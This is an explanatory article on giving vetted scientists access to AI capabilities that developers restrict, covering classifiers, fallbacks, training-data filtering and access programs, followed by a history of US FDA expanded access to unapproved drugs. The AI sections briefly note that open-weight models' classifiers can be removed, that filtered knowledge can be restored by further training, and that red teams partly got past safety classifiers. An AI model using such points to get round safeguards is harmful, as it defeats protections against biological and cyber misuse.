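# Expanded access to restricted AI capabilities for medical and scientific users

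## Restricted AI capabilities and what an exception is

Expanded access to restricted AI capabilities is the practice of giving vetted doctors, scientists and institutions AI help that a model's developer blocks or withholds from everyone else. The restrictions are recent. The strongest models of 2026 can do some of the work of expert biologists, and their developers fear that the same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, therefore block part of that work for ordinary users and let researchers apply separately for access. The term "expanded access" comes from medicine, where it refers to the US legal route for patients to get an unapproved drug outside a clinical trial.

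### Basic terms

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccine development, in which scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash. A ban on this dangerous step would also have prevented the drug's development.

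An AI developer usually sees only the text of a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone who wants to cause harm might need it too. Refusing fails the vaccine designer (an over-refusal), while answering may help the person who wants to cause harm (an under-refusal). Reading the conversation more closely does not show which of them is asking, because anyone can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory. The paper proposes using evidence about the user that is hard to fake, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate.

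How much a wrong answer matters depends on uplift. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained uplift as information or advice that helps a malicious person cause serious harm and that the person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. A fact in every microbiology textbook therefore gives no uplift, however alarming the subject, and a restriction is much less useful once the same help is freely available elsewhere.

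Developers run safety classifiers to stop requests that might give uplift. These are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and intervene when the content looks risky. A classifier can err by stopping harmless requests or by missing harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary cautiously, so the classifier also stops a safety margin of content that is very likely benign. On Fable 5, a stopped request goes to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. This is called a fallback, and the user sees a notice when it happens. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions redirected in this way.

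When a fallback has a weaker model answer instead, the restriction harms an honest user only to the extent that the weaker model's answer is worse. A student asking how vaccines work may lose nothing, while a specialist at the forefront of the field is more likely to need what the weaker model lacks.

### How developers withhold a capability, and what an exception can undo

The bluntest way to restrict a capability is not to release the model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic instead gave access to roughly 50 organizations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). The developer can make an exception simply by adding another organization to the list, and the model stays on the developer's servers.

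A developer can also release the model and block some subjects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. The exception is to relax the classifiers for an approved customer. Developers also train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and these refusals are harder to vary from user to user. Wybitul thinks a model could in theory learn to take verified credentials into account, but expects the result to be more opaque than a filter outside the model.

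The remaining method is to leave hazardous data out of the model's training. It is common among biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Developers typically release these tools as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that developers use this method because people with their own copy of a model can often remove its classifiers. For this reason, the developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the developers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins.

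In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching protein models with and without viral proteins in the training data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on everything else. The performance gap on viral proteins grew with model size. They concluded that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

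A filtered model is less useful to a legitimate virologist, and approving the virologist does not restore the knowledge the developer left out. Further training can supply most of it. Maiwald and colleagues found that this took only a modest budget, so they do not call the safeguard durable. A developer can also prepare for exceptions from the start, using a training technique that confines hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model. Trusted users then get one version, and everyone else gets another with that part removed. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) applies the exception to the data itself, letting approved researchers bring their code to a secured collection and work there without taking the records away.

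Some proposals combine blocking with filtering. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse the right biological questions, recommends that developers remove one class of content from training data and refuse it to almost everyone, and open a different class to verified scientists under institutional oversight. The choice of method therefore affects how easily a developer can make exceptions, and the developer may make that choice long before any researcher applies for one.

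### The parts of an access program

An access program is a standing procedure that gives vetted users a restricted capability, subject to conditions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* includes most of the usual parts of such a program in its application form and contract terms.

- Eligibility decides who may apply at all. OpenAI's form is for organizations, and the proposed research has to fit the institution's mission. A separate scheme, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, takes only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company.
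- Vetting is the check on who an applicant is, where they work and what they intend to do. OpenAI wants a verifiable identity, an affiliation and proof of authority to apply for the organization. OpenAI adds a government ID check on its form for advanced life-science models. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) would go further and borrow the "know your customer" rules of banking, with searches of terrorist lists and of the applicant's past queries.
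- Scope is what the approval opens, and it is rarely everything. Under the special access program the models give more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponization. Anthropic planned in June 2026 to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers and to leave the cybersecurity ones on.
- Conditions are the duties that come with access. OpenAI's customers must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by their own staff and a named person who oversees use of the program. They have 24 hours to report any suspected misuse.
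- Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page sets a default of 30 days' storage of customers' traffic for safety checks.
- Renewal and withdrawal govern how access continues or ends. OpenAI can demand new documents before it lets a customer carry on, and can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

A company can withdraw access within minutes if the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot do so once a laboratory has copied the model.

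Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, no honest user is worse off, because they can still accept the refusal instead of going through the check. Safety need not suffer either, provided the check deters nearly all adversaries. That deterrence is crucial because a program also makes approved users' credentials worth stealing. OpenAI's conditions on staff misuse and rapid notice are meant to reduce that risk.

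Honest users do lose something, however, when a developer starts requiring verification for questions that anyone could previously ask. Wybitul estimates from data on the use of Claude that even a crude rule covering every query related to pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since such queries may make up most of a virologist's use of the model.

### Paid plans and safety testing

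Companies also offer scientists plans that can resemble access programs but only lower the price or raise the amount of use, without lifting a restriction. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced 10,000 seats for researchers, free at the standard level and $15 a month for five times the usage, along with credits of up to $50,000 per project. Applicants for the seats must lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution and pass verification. Biologists and chemists who got a seat stayed on the company's less capable Opus models for their professional work because the block on Fable remained. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* likewise gives free use of its frontier models, with training and support.

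Customers also cannot get the exception by paying more. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same list price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Customers can pay double for a faster version of Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic sells it only to organizations that have already passed the vetting.

Outside safety testers also get special access, but they need the capability, or a chance to attack the safeguard, to find out whether the protection works, whereas medical researchers need the capability for their own work. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had outside red teams (specialists who look for weaknesses by attacking a system) try to get past the model's cybersecurity classifiers. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, made some progress in a brief first test. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats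 access for auditors and red-teamers as a class that cuts across its tiers of users.

### From "structured access" to the releases of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of its language model GPT-2, which could write convincing fake news. Some researchers supported the decision and others scoffed at it, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released smaller versions first. For its next model, GPT-3, it gave approved users access over the internet and sorted their projects into those it generally allowed, those it banned and those it would judge case by case.

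*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this second method and set out its theory. Structured access means controlling how users interact with an AI system, to prevent them from doing harm with it and from escaping the controls by altering or copying it. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. A developer can publish the model file, or keep the file and let people use the model only in certain ways.

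Publishing only part of the information about a dual-use technology works badly, because no amount of know-how permits only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had shown this with a chatbot called DialoGPT. They worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the code online, which made every use possible. By the same reasoning, Shevlane does not count the handling of GPT-2 as structured access. The smaller versions were weaker at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them.

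Shevlane also noted that a developer could restrict who uses a model instead of what it is trained on. For example, a developer can keep a language model out of medical diagnosis by vetting users and turning away those who want it for that purpose, without removing medical text from the training data. An exception for trusted users also relies on vetting, but uses it to grant access to a restricted capability.

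By 2025, several authors were proposing such exceptions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed giving verified virologists who study pathogens access to dual-use capabilities, and revoking it if they tried to misuse the system. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) described a version for computer security in which filters block dual-use requests from most users, but authorized researchers can log in and make them under closer monitoring. Restrictions on biology were still light. In September, Anthropic (2025) described the protections on its Claude Opus 4 model as narrowly focused on certain tasks.

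Restricted releases became common in 2026. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice of an April TIME article, cites Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, as examples. Since November, life scientists have been able to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through their own verification program.

### The question and the disputes around it

The medical comparison makes it look easier than it is to decide whether vetted medical and scientific users should be exempt from these restrictions, and on what terms. A patient who takes an unapproved drug bears most of the risk, but if a malicious person gains access to an approved laboratory's account, the harm may fall on people who never asked for access or agreed to the risk (third-party harm).

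Fairness is disputed. Wybitul warns that a program built on official certificates would shut out legitimate researchers in countries that do not issue them, and suggests manual approval until they do. Contract terms can have a similar effect if they require someone to be responsible for insider threats. A large research institute probably has such a person already, but a small clinic or a new laboratory may not.

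People also disagree about who should decide. The gatekeepers, who grant or refuse access, are now mostly the companies that sell the models, though Anthropic says it is setting up its life-science program in partnership with the US government. Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in developers with a commercial interest, and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. Shevlane added that open release would not distribute this power, because it lets each user use the technology but gives nobody a say in the rules for others. Shevlane's answer to the objection works only if such outside standards exist, and a contract that leaves decisions to one company's sole discretion does not provide them.

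The last dispute is over what anyone learns from the use of an exception. Companies keep monitoring records for a limited purpose. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to use stored traffic on its Mythos-class models only for safety, which includes finding harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly stopped, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These limits protect researchers' unpublished work, but they also mean that evidence on whether the access led to a treatment or only saved someone a few hours has to come from somewhere else.

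## Expanded access to unapproved drugs in the United States

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Many of the people who take a drug before approval are volunteers in clinical trials, but some seriously ill patients get it through expanded access instead. Individual patients have received such exceptions for decades, and US regulators have kept count of them.

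FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026), a guidance document for companies, doctors and ethics boards, distinguishes expanded access from clinical trials by purpose. Researchers run trials to learn whether a drug is safe and effective, while doctors use expanded access mainly to diagnose, monitor or treat a patient's disease. The agency avoids the common term "compassionate use" because its regulations do not define the term and people disagree about what it includes. Doctors can also use expanded access for a drug that its maker withdrew for safety reasons, if the benefits still outweigh the risks for a few patients, and for an approved drug under restricted distribution when a patient cannot get it through the restricted program.

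A patient who gets a drug that is still in the first phase of trials is probably getting one that FDA will never approve. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a ten-year study in which 9.6 percent of the drugs that entered that phase eventually won approval.

### From AIDS activism to the 2009 rules

FDA began helping individual patients get unapproved drugs in the 1970s, but no regulation described how to request them. In 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying before companies could finish trials, FDA set up a formal program. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development* lists its conditions, all of which still apply: the patient had to have a serious or immediately life-threatening illness and no approved alternative, and providing the drug could not compromise ongoing trials. A qualified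 doctor had to prescribe the drug, the patient had to consent and the manufacturer had to agree to supply it.

Activists wanted drugs earlier than the 1987 program usually provided them. They and their allies in government proposed a "parallel track", which would give people with AIDS who could not join a trial access to the drug while the trial was running. The US Public Health Service adopted the policy in 1992 for HIV-related illness. The policy depended on limiting the parallel track to people who could not join a trial, because a trial cannot recruit enough volunteers if everyone can get the drug without joining.

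Cancer patients took up the cause in the following decade. *Going "social" to access experimental and potentially life-saving treatment* (Mackey and Schoenfeld, 2016) describes the campaign of Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old with head and neck cancer who tried to get the experimental drug Erbitux and died in June 2001. Her death led to the founding of the Abigail Alliance, which lobbied Congress and sued the FDA. The Alliance lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled that patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs, so they can only request an exception.

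The current rules date from August 2009. FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009) presented them as a way to improve access for seriously ill patients who had no other treatment and might benefit from an investigational drug. They replaced the older provisions with a single set of criteria and three sizes of program. A companion rule set out when companies may charge for an investigational drug and which costs they may recover.

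### How a request moves

A request typically begins when a doctor with a dying patient learns of a promising drug in trials that the patient cannot join. The doctor first asks the company to supply the drug. If the company agrees, it writes a letter that lets FDA consult the confidential file it has already submitted. The file covers the drug's manufacture and its effects in animals, which the doctor would otherwise have to document.

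The doctor then applies to FDA. Until 2016 this meant filling in the 26-item form that companies use to start a clinical trial. According to GAO, a new form for single patients cut this to 11 items, and FDA officials estimated that it takes 45 minutes on average to complete. Unless FDA objects, treatment can begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, or sooner if it gives permission.

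An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on people, must also approve the treatment after reviewing the plan and the consent form. GAO heard complaints that this step was slow, partly because some boards see such a request only once every few years and some still insisted on the longer application form. For a single patient, the doctor can now ask FDA to let the board's chair or another designated member decide alone. The patient must consent knowing that FDA has not found the drug safe or effective for the disease. If the patient is a child, a parent or guardian gives permission, and the child must usually agree too if capable of doing so.

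In an emergency, a doctor can request the drug by phone, and FDA can authorize treatment immediately, before receiving a written application. The doctor must submit the application within 15 working days and notify the ethics board of the treatment within five working days. FDA reserves this procedure for patients who need the drug within hours or before the next business day. It generally does not accept emergency requests for drugs meant to slow a chronic disease.

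FDA normally authorizes a single course of treatment for a set time, though it can allow longer use for a chronic illness. During treatment, the sponsor (the doctor or the company) must report any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. After treatment, the doctor sends FDA a written summary of the results, including any harm to the patient.

FDA's review also draws on trial data that companies submit in confidence, so the agency may know of an unpublished side effect that the doctor does not. FDA acknowledges that it may therefore judge the risk differently from the doctor, and that it usually cannot share the information behind its decision.

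### The criteria and the three program sizes

FDA has to find four things before it lets any request proceed:

- The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease. "Immediately life-threatening" means that death is reasonably likely within months, or that premature death is likely without early treatment. A "serious" disease has a substantial effect on day-to-day functioning.
- No comparable or satisfactory alternative treatment exists.
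- The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable given the disease.
- Providing the drug will not interfere with the trials that could support its approval, or otherwise compromise its development for that use.

For a single patient, the doctor must also judge that the drug probably poses no greater risk than the disease. FDA must determine that the patient cannot get the drug in a trial or through another program.

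The rule on trials protects future patients, who depend on trials to find out whether a drug works. Patients may prefer expanded access because they are sure to get the drug, while trial volunteers may get a placebo. One manufacturer told GAO that it could struggle to fill its trials as more patients learned about expanded access. FDA therefore expects patients who seek expanded access to be ineligible for current trials or unable to reach one, for example because they live too far away.

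The risk that expanded access will draw volunteers away from a trial grows with the size of the program. It is greatest for rare diseases, where even a series of single-patient requests can use up the few available volunteers. For those diseases, FDA generally wants well-controlled trials to start before anyone gets the drug through expanded access. The agency can ask a company with a large program for a timetable of its trials, check whether recruitment is suffering, and stop the program if it is. The risk is small once the trials needed for approval are complete.

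The evidence required also rises with the number of patients.

| Program | Patients | What FDA must find beyond the general criteria | Earliest start, except in emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual patient | One | The patient cannot get the drug in a trial or another program | 30 days after a new application, or sooner if FDA agrees |
| Intermediate-size | Two to potentially hundreds | Enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about that size, and at least early signs or a plausible reason that the drug works | 30 days after a new application, or sooner if FDA agrees |
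| Treatment (widespread use) | Large populations | Controlled trials are under way or complete, the company is actively seeking approval, and there is stronger evidence of safety and benefit | 30 days, or sooner if FDA agrees |

A company that already has a file with the FDA can add an individual or intermediate-size program to it and start treatment once the FDA has received the plan and the ethics board has approved it. The FDA keeps the 30-day wait for widespread use because that would expose more people to the drug.

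The rules set no fixed number of patients at which a program must move to a larger size category. When requests for the same drug accumulate, FDA may ask the company to combine them into a group program, which reduces paperwork and repeated ethics reviews. Some companies do this without being asked. One told GAO that after a single request it considers whether others are likely to follow and, if so, prepares a program for the whole group.

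### What FDA does with the requests

FDA allows almost all expanded access requests to proceed. GAO counted 5,753 requests in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, or about 1,400 a year, and FDA allowed 5,697 of them (99 percent). About 96 percent of the requests were for single patients, and more than four in ten of those were emergencies. The total number of patients is unknown because FDA does not record how many people the group programs treat. One company had given its drug to 400 patients through a single program.

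The numbers have since risen. The totals below add up the figures for drugs and biological products such as vaccines in FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*.

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Allowed to proceed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,980 | 1,940 | 98.0% |
| 2020 | 9,434 | 9,379 | 99.4% |
| 2021 | 2,409 | 2,391 | 99.3% |
| 2022 | 2,558 | 2,508 | 98.0% |
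| 2023 | 2,398 | 2,362 | 98.5% |

The jump in 2020 came from more than 6,000 emergency requests for biological products in the first year of COVID-19, most of them probably for plasma from recovered patients. FDA is evidently stricter when a request would expose more people. Over the five years it allowed about 99 percent of requests for single patients, 89 percent of those for intermediate-size groups (210 of 237), and 91 percent of those for widespread use (103 of 113).

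The FDA also answers quickly. Between 2012 and 2015, its median response time for emergency requests was less than a day. For non-emergency single-patient requests that it allowed, the median was 3 days for drugs and 19 days for biological products, according to GAO. Group applications that needed a new file usually took the full 30 days.

FDA's few refusals suggest that its review is more than a formality. Jarow, Lemery, Bugin and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2*, reviewed FDA's records of almost 9,000 requests over ten years and found 62 refusals, 38 of them in emergency cases. The most common reasons for refusing emergency requests were that the patient was stable on current treatment and that the situation was not an emergency. Reasons for the other refusals included unsafe doses, evidence that the drug did not work for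 the disease, and incomplete applications.

The study also examined a random sample of 150 non-emergency requests that FDA had allowed, and found that the agency had recommended changes to the dose, safety monitoring or consent form in 11 percent of them. By that measure, FDA corrects far more requests than it refuses. The study cannot show how many patients benefited from the changes, and its authors work for the agency that runs the program. But a reviewer with access to the company's data can catch a wrong dose that a doctor using the drug for the first time may miss.

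The 99 percent figure covers only requests that reached FDA. Doctors usually secure the company's agreement before they apply, so a patient whom the company turns down does not appear in the agency's statistics. GAO found that little was known about how many such patients there are. *Expanded Access INDs*, from the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reports critics' view that barriers keep vast numbers of patients from requesting access. On that view, the near-perfect approval rate reflects how many patients are filtered out before a request reaches FDA.

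### How often an exception has halted a drug's development

Companies worry that a very sick patient will be harmed or die while taking their drug and that FDA will respond with a clinical hold, an order to stop giving the drug to people. A hold can delay the drug's approval and so keep it from other patients. It would hurt small companies with a single product the most.

Adverse events under expanded access have seldom contributed to FDA holds on drug development. FDA staff examined more than 10,000 expanded access requests from 2005 to 2014, involving 1,033 commercial drug programs. Such events contributed to holds on two of those programs, or 0.2 percent. Over the same period, FDA put about 8 percent of commercial programs on hold for any reason. According to slides published by the National Academies, FDA lifted one of the two holds some months later, and the other was a partial hold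 that applied only to a specific group of patients. Both companies continued developing their drugs after addressing the problem, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

Marketing decisions follow the same pattern. FDA made 321 of them between 2010 and 2016, and no refusal was based on adverse events from expanded access. Drugs that patients had received through expanded access were approved more often (84 percent) than the others (76 percent). Companies are more willing to share drugs that are already doing well in trials, so this difference does not mean that expanded access helps a drug get approved.

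In 2017 GAO still found manufacturers who did not know how FDA would use adverse event data from expanded access, and some said that the uncertainty could lead them to refuse patients. GAO reviewed nine FDA documents written for companies, and only one mentioned the subject, without giving examples. GAO recommended a clearer statement, and FDA agreed. The agency now says that it does not intend to refuse approval or impose a hold solely because of an adverse event under expanded access. It explains that these patients are often sicker than trial volunteers and may be taking other treatments, so doctors cannot easily tell what caused the harm. Many of the people GAO later interviewed found the new wording helpful, but some companies were still worried, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Program Improving, But Sponsor Concerns Linger*.

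The same weaknesses limit what expanded access can show about a drug. Without a comparison group, a patient's recovery is poor evidence that the drug worked. Rare side effects are easier to detect than benefits, especially in a large program. The main trial of dinutuximab, a drug for the childhood cancer neuroblastoma, had 226 patients, while an expanded access program had 793. According to the slides from the National Academies, FDA considered the program's safety data before approving the drug, and the drug's label describes them.

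*Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* examined 398 expanded access programs in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's register of studies, and found that only 2 percent had reported results there.

### The company decides

FDA can refuse a request but cannot make a company supply a drug. The manufacturer decides first and its refusal is final, so it usually determines whether a patient gets the drug. GAO asked nine manufacturers how they decide. Like FDA, they consider how ill the patient is, whether the patient could join a trial and whether the likely benefit outweighs the risk. They also have concerns that are not among the legal criteria.

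Supply is one concern for companies, which often make only as much of a drug as the current trial needs, so an early request may take doses from the trial. Staff time and money are also concerns, particularly at small firms where the same few people would have to handle requests and run trials. One manufacturer asked whether helping one patient would ethically oblige it to help everyone who asked. Another feared that news of a refusal could spread on social media and frighten off investors. That fear favors patients who can attract attention over others with equal medical need.

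Companies tend to open expanded access programs late in development, when they know more about the drug and have more of it. *Availability of Investigational Medicines* (Puthumana, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examined programs for 92 drugs that FDA eventually approved. The median program opened 10 months before approval, and about 70 percent opened within six months before or after the company applied to sell the drug. For these drugs, expanded access mostly shortened the wait at the end of development. The sample leaves out drugs that failed, so it doesn't cover patients who got a drug that never reached the market.

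Estimates of how often that happens differ widely. The study of 398 registered programs found that FDA had approved 76 percent of the 210 drugs the programs provided. In an FDA study reported by RAPS, the share was about 30 percent of the drugs that doctors had requested. The registered programs probably include more drugs near the end of testing, while doctors also make single requests for drugs at early stages. However, doctors requested the more successful drugs more often, so 64 percent of the requests in the FDA study (3,365 of 5,298) were for drugs that the agency later approved.

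Congress lets companies decide whether to provide an unapproved drug, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires a company developing a drug for a serious disease to publish its policy on expanded access. The policy must name a contact, describe how to apply, give the general criteria the company uses to judge requests, and state how soon the company will acknowledge them. It must also link to the drug's entry in the government register. Under a 2017 law, the company must publish the policy by the start of its first phase 2 or phase 3 trial, or within 15 days of receiving one of FDA's designations for faster development, whichever comes first.

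Publishing a policy does not commit a company to supplying its drug. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support FDA's work, runs a directory of the policies, with contact details and the time each company expects to need (five days for 4SC, a developer of cancer drugs). A clear policy can save a doctor from wasting a dying patient's time on a hopeless application, and it gives patients a rule to hold the company to. But the law does not require a company to publish how many requests it receives or refuses, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows its own criteria.

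Some states passed "right to try" laws that limited legal liability to encourage companies to supply unapproved drugs. A 2018 federal law let patients and companies bypass the FDA. Neither the state laws nor the federal law requires companies to provide their drugs.

### Josh Hardy and Chimerix

In March 2014 Chimerix, a small biotech company, had to make this decision in public. Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old from Fredericksburg, Virginia, had developed an adenovirus infection after a bone marrow transplant. Adenoviruses usually cause colds, but they can kill a patient whose immune system is not working. An existing intravenous drug had damaged his kidneys, according to BioCentury's *Chimerix, FDA agree on trial for brincidofovir* (2014). His doctors suggested brincidofovir, an antiviral that Chimerix was still testing. There was already some evidence that it worked against this infection,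 though much of it was anecdotal (Thiel, *Did Chimerix, Inc. Set A Bad Example For Biopharma?*, 2014).

Chimerix refused. Its president, Kenneth Moch, said the company had limited time and resources while it was pushing for approval. Clinical Leader (2014) put the cost of treating Hardy under compassionate use at $50,000. The company had also turned down other patients, so an exception for him would have been hard to explain to their families.

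His family and supporters launched a "Save Josh" campaign on Facebook and Twitter, and the story spread around the world. Within days, on March 11, Chimerix announced an agreement with FDA to open a trial rather than grant an individual exception. The trial would give the drug to all 20 participants, who would be patients with weakened immune systems and adenovirus infections. Hardy became the first patient on March 12. After two doses, the amount of virus in his blood had fallen from 250,000 copies per milliliter to 1,000, his mother told BioCentury (*Child responding to Chimerix's brincidofovir*, 2014).

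Observers disagreed about whether Chimerix had given in. BioEdge's *Compassionate use on trial* reported that the company had changed its mind after the campaign. BioWorld's *Rock to the left, hard place to the right* argued that the company had not given in, because it had not opened compassionate use to everyone who asked.

The trial partly answered the company's objection, because Chimerix and FDA planned to continue it as a phase 3 study, the large type of trial used to support approval. Money spent on these patients would therefore also produce evidence about the drug. Drug Discovery and Development's *Chimerix Gets OK for Brincidofovir Pilot Trial, Gives Drug to Sick Boy* (2014) reported the company's statement that Hardy's story had helped speed its talks with FDA. Another 19 patients could join on medical grounds without a campaign of their own.

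The campaign still determined when the trial opened and who entered it first. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan cautioned against letting emotion decide such cases. A week later, Duke Science & Society's *The FDA vs. the flash mob* described how the parents of Ryan Dunne, a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, were also using publicity to press the FDA to approve experimental drugs for his disease before the decisive trials. Campaigns for adults had also drawn wide attention. Brookings Institution's *Four As of Expanding Access to Life-Saving Treatments and Regulatory Implications* cites the one for Andrea Sloan, a 45-year-old with ovarian cancer who sought a drug from BioMarin. The flurry of cases led Brookings to bring together companies, ethicists and an FDA official to discuss how to handle them.

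In a large trial that Chimerix reported at the end of 2015, brincidofovir failed to prevent cytomegalovirus infections in transplant patients, and more patients died in the group taking it than in the placebo group. FDA approved the drug for smallpox in 2021, using animal studies as evidence that it works, and its label carries a warning of a higher risk of death with longer use. These results show why a company might want a controlled trial before treating many more patients because of encouraging cases, though they don't show that Hardy's doctors were wrong to ask for a short course when he had few other options.

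### The Janssen panel

In May 2015 Janssen, the pharmaceutical arm of Johnson & Johnson, announced a partnership with Caplan's Division of Medical Ethics at New York University's medical school. Janssen was receiving many requests for daratumumab, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma that FDA had not yet approved. It wanted help allocating the drug fairly and transparently among patients outside its trials, and tried to keep publicity from influencing its decisions. The division set up a Compassionate Use Advisory Committee of medical experts, bioethicists and patient representatives.

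The committee met weekly. Janssen removed the patients' identities from the requests before sending them, so the members could weigh a patient's illness and earlier treatment without knowing whether the patient was famous or had a campaign behind them. The committee judged each request against criteria it had written, then recommended what Janssen should do.

Between July and December 2015 the committee reviewed 76 requests and recommended that Janssen approve 60 of them, or 79 percent. Janssen approved all 60, according to GAO. FDA, by comparison, was letting 99 percent of its requests proceed. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, since the committee's figure covers a single cancer drug over six months, but they fit the view that most selection happens before a request reaches the regulator.

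An outside panel of this kind answers the complaint that a company favors whoever causes it the most trouble, but the company keeps control in other respects. Janssen chose which drug to submit to the process and could have rejected the committee's advice. The committee could not increase the supply, and it considered only patients whose doctors had known to ask.

Janssen's pilot also had modest capacity. It handled about three requests a week for one drug, while some of the manufacturers that spoke to GAO had received several hundred requests. A small company might struggle to pay for weekly meetings of specialists on top of the cost of the drug. Janssen was still satisfied enough with the pilot that it planned to extend it to other investigational drugs.

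## The Right to Try Act and what followed

The Abigail Alliance, the patient group founded after Abigail Burroughs died, wanted terminally ill patients to have a right to unapproved drugs instead of a chance to request them. In April 2003, FDA told the Alliance that the group's approach would give almost total weight to early availability and little to knowledge of a drug's benefits and dangers. In June, the Alliance petitioned FDA to let companies sell some drugs to these patients after phase 1, the first stage of human trials, which usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests safety. It accepted that longer testing makes sense for patients with other treatments, but argued that people with none could die waiting for it. The Alliance then sued FDA.

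### The claim of a constitutional right

A federal trial court dismissed the case in 2004, but the Alliance won on appeal in May 2006, by two votes to one. The majority, as summarized by the law firm Ropes & Gray (2006), used a test from a 1997 Supreme Court case, *Washington v. Glucksberg*. Under that test, a right that the Constitution does not mention can be fundamental if a court can describe it carefully and trace it deep into the country's history. The judges described a narrow right to drugs that had passed phase 1, limited to mentally competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved alternative and whose doctor advised the drug. They found that for most of US history the government had not blocked access to new drugs. They also relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case about refusing life-sustaining treatment, and reasoned that a patient who may refuse such treatment must also be free to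 obtain it.

The ruling sent the case back to the trial court without opening access to any drug. FDA would have had to show there that its policy was narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest. That hearing never took place, because all ten judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reheard the appeal, and the court ruled against the Alliance by eight votes to two in August 2007. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented in 2006, wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Judith Rogers, who had written the 2006 opinion, was one of the two dissenters.

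In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the Alliance argued that the government did not require proof that drugs work until 1962. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that nobody had yet proved the drugs at issue safe either, and that governments had regulated drug safety for much longer. Virginia passed a law against excessive dispensing in 1736, and by 1870 at least 25 states and territories had laws on impure drugs. The judges added that a lack of earlier regulation proves little, since speed limits are also recent and nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like.

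The Alliance also drew on old legal doctrines, such as self-defense, that excuse people in mortal danger from ordinary rules. The majority answered that these doctrines cover reasonable or necessary steps, and that nobody can know whether an experimental drug is necessary until trials end. Most such drugs give no benefit. The majority also thought *Cruzan* did not help the Alliance, because a tradition of protecting people from forced treatment does not entitle anyone to a particular product. Without a fundamental right at stake, FDA needed only a rational reason for its policy, and protecting patients from potentially unsafe drugs was enough.

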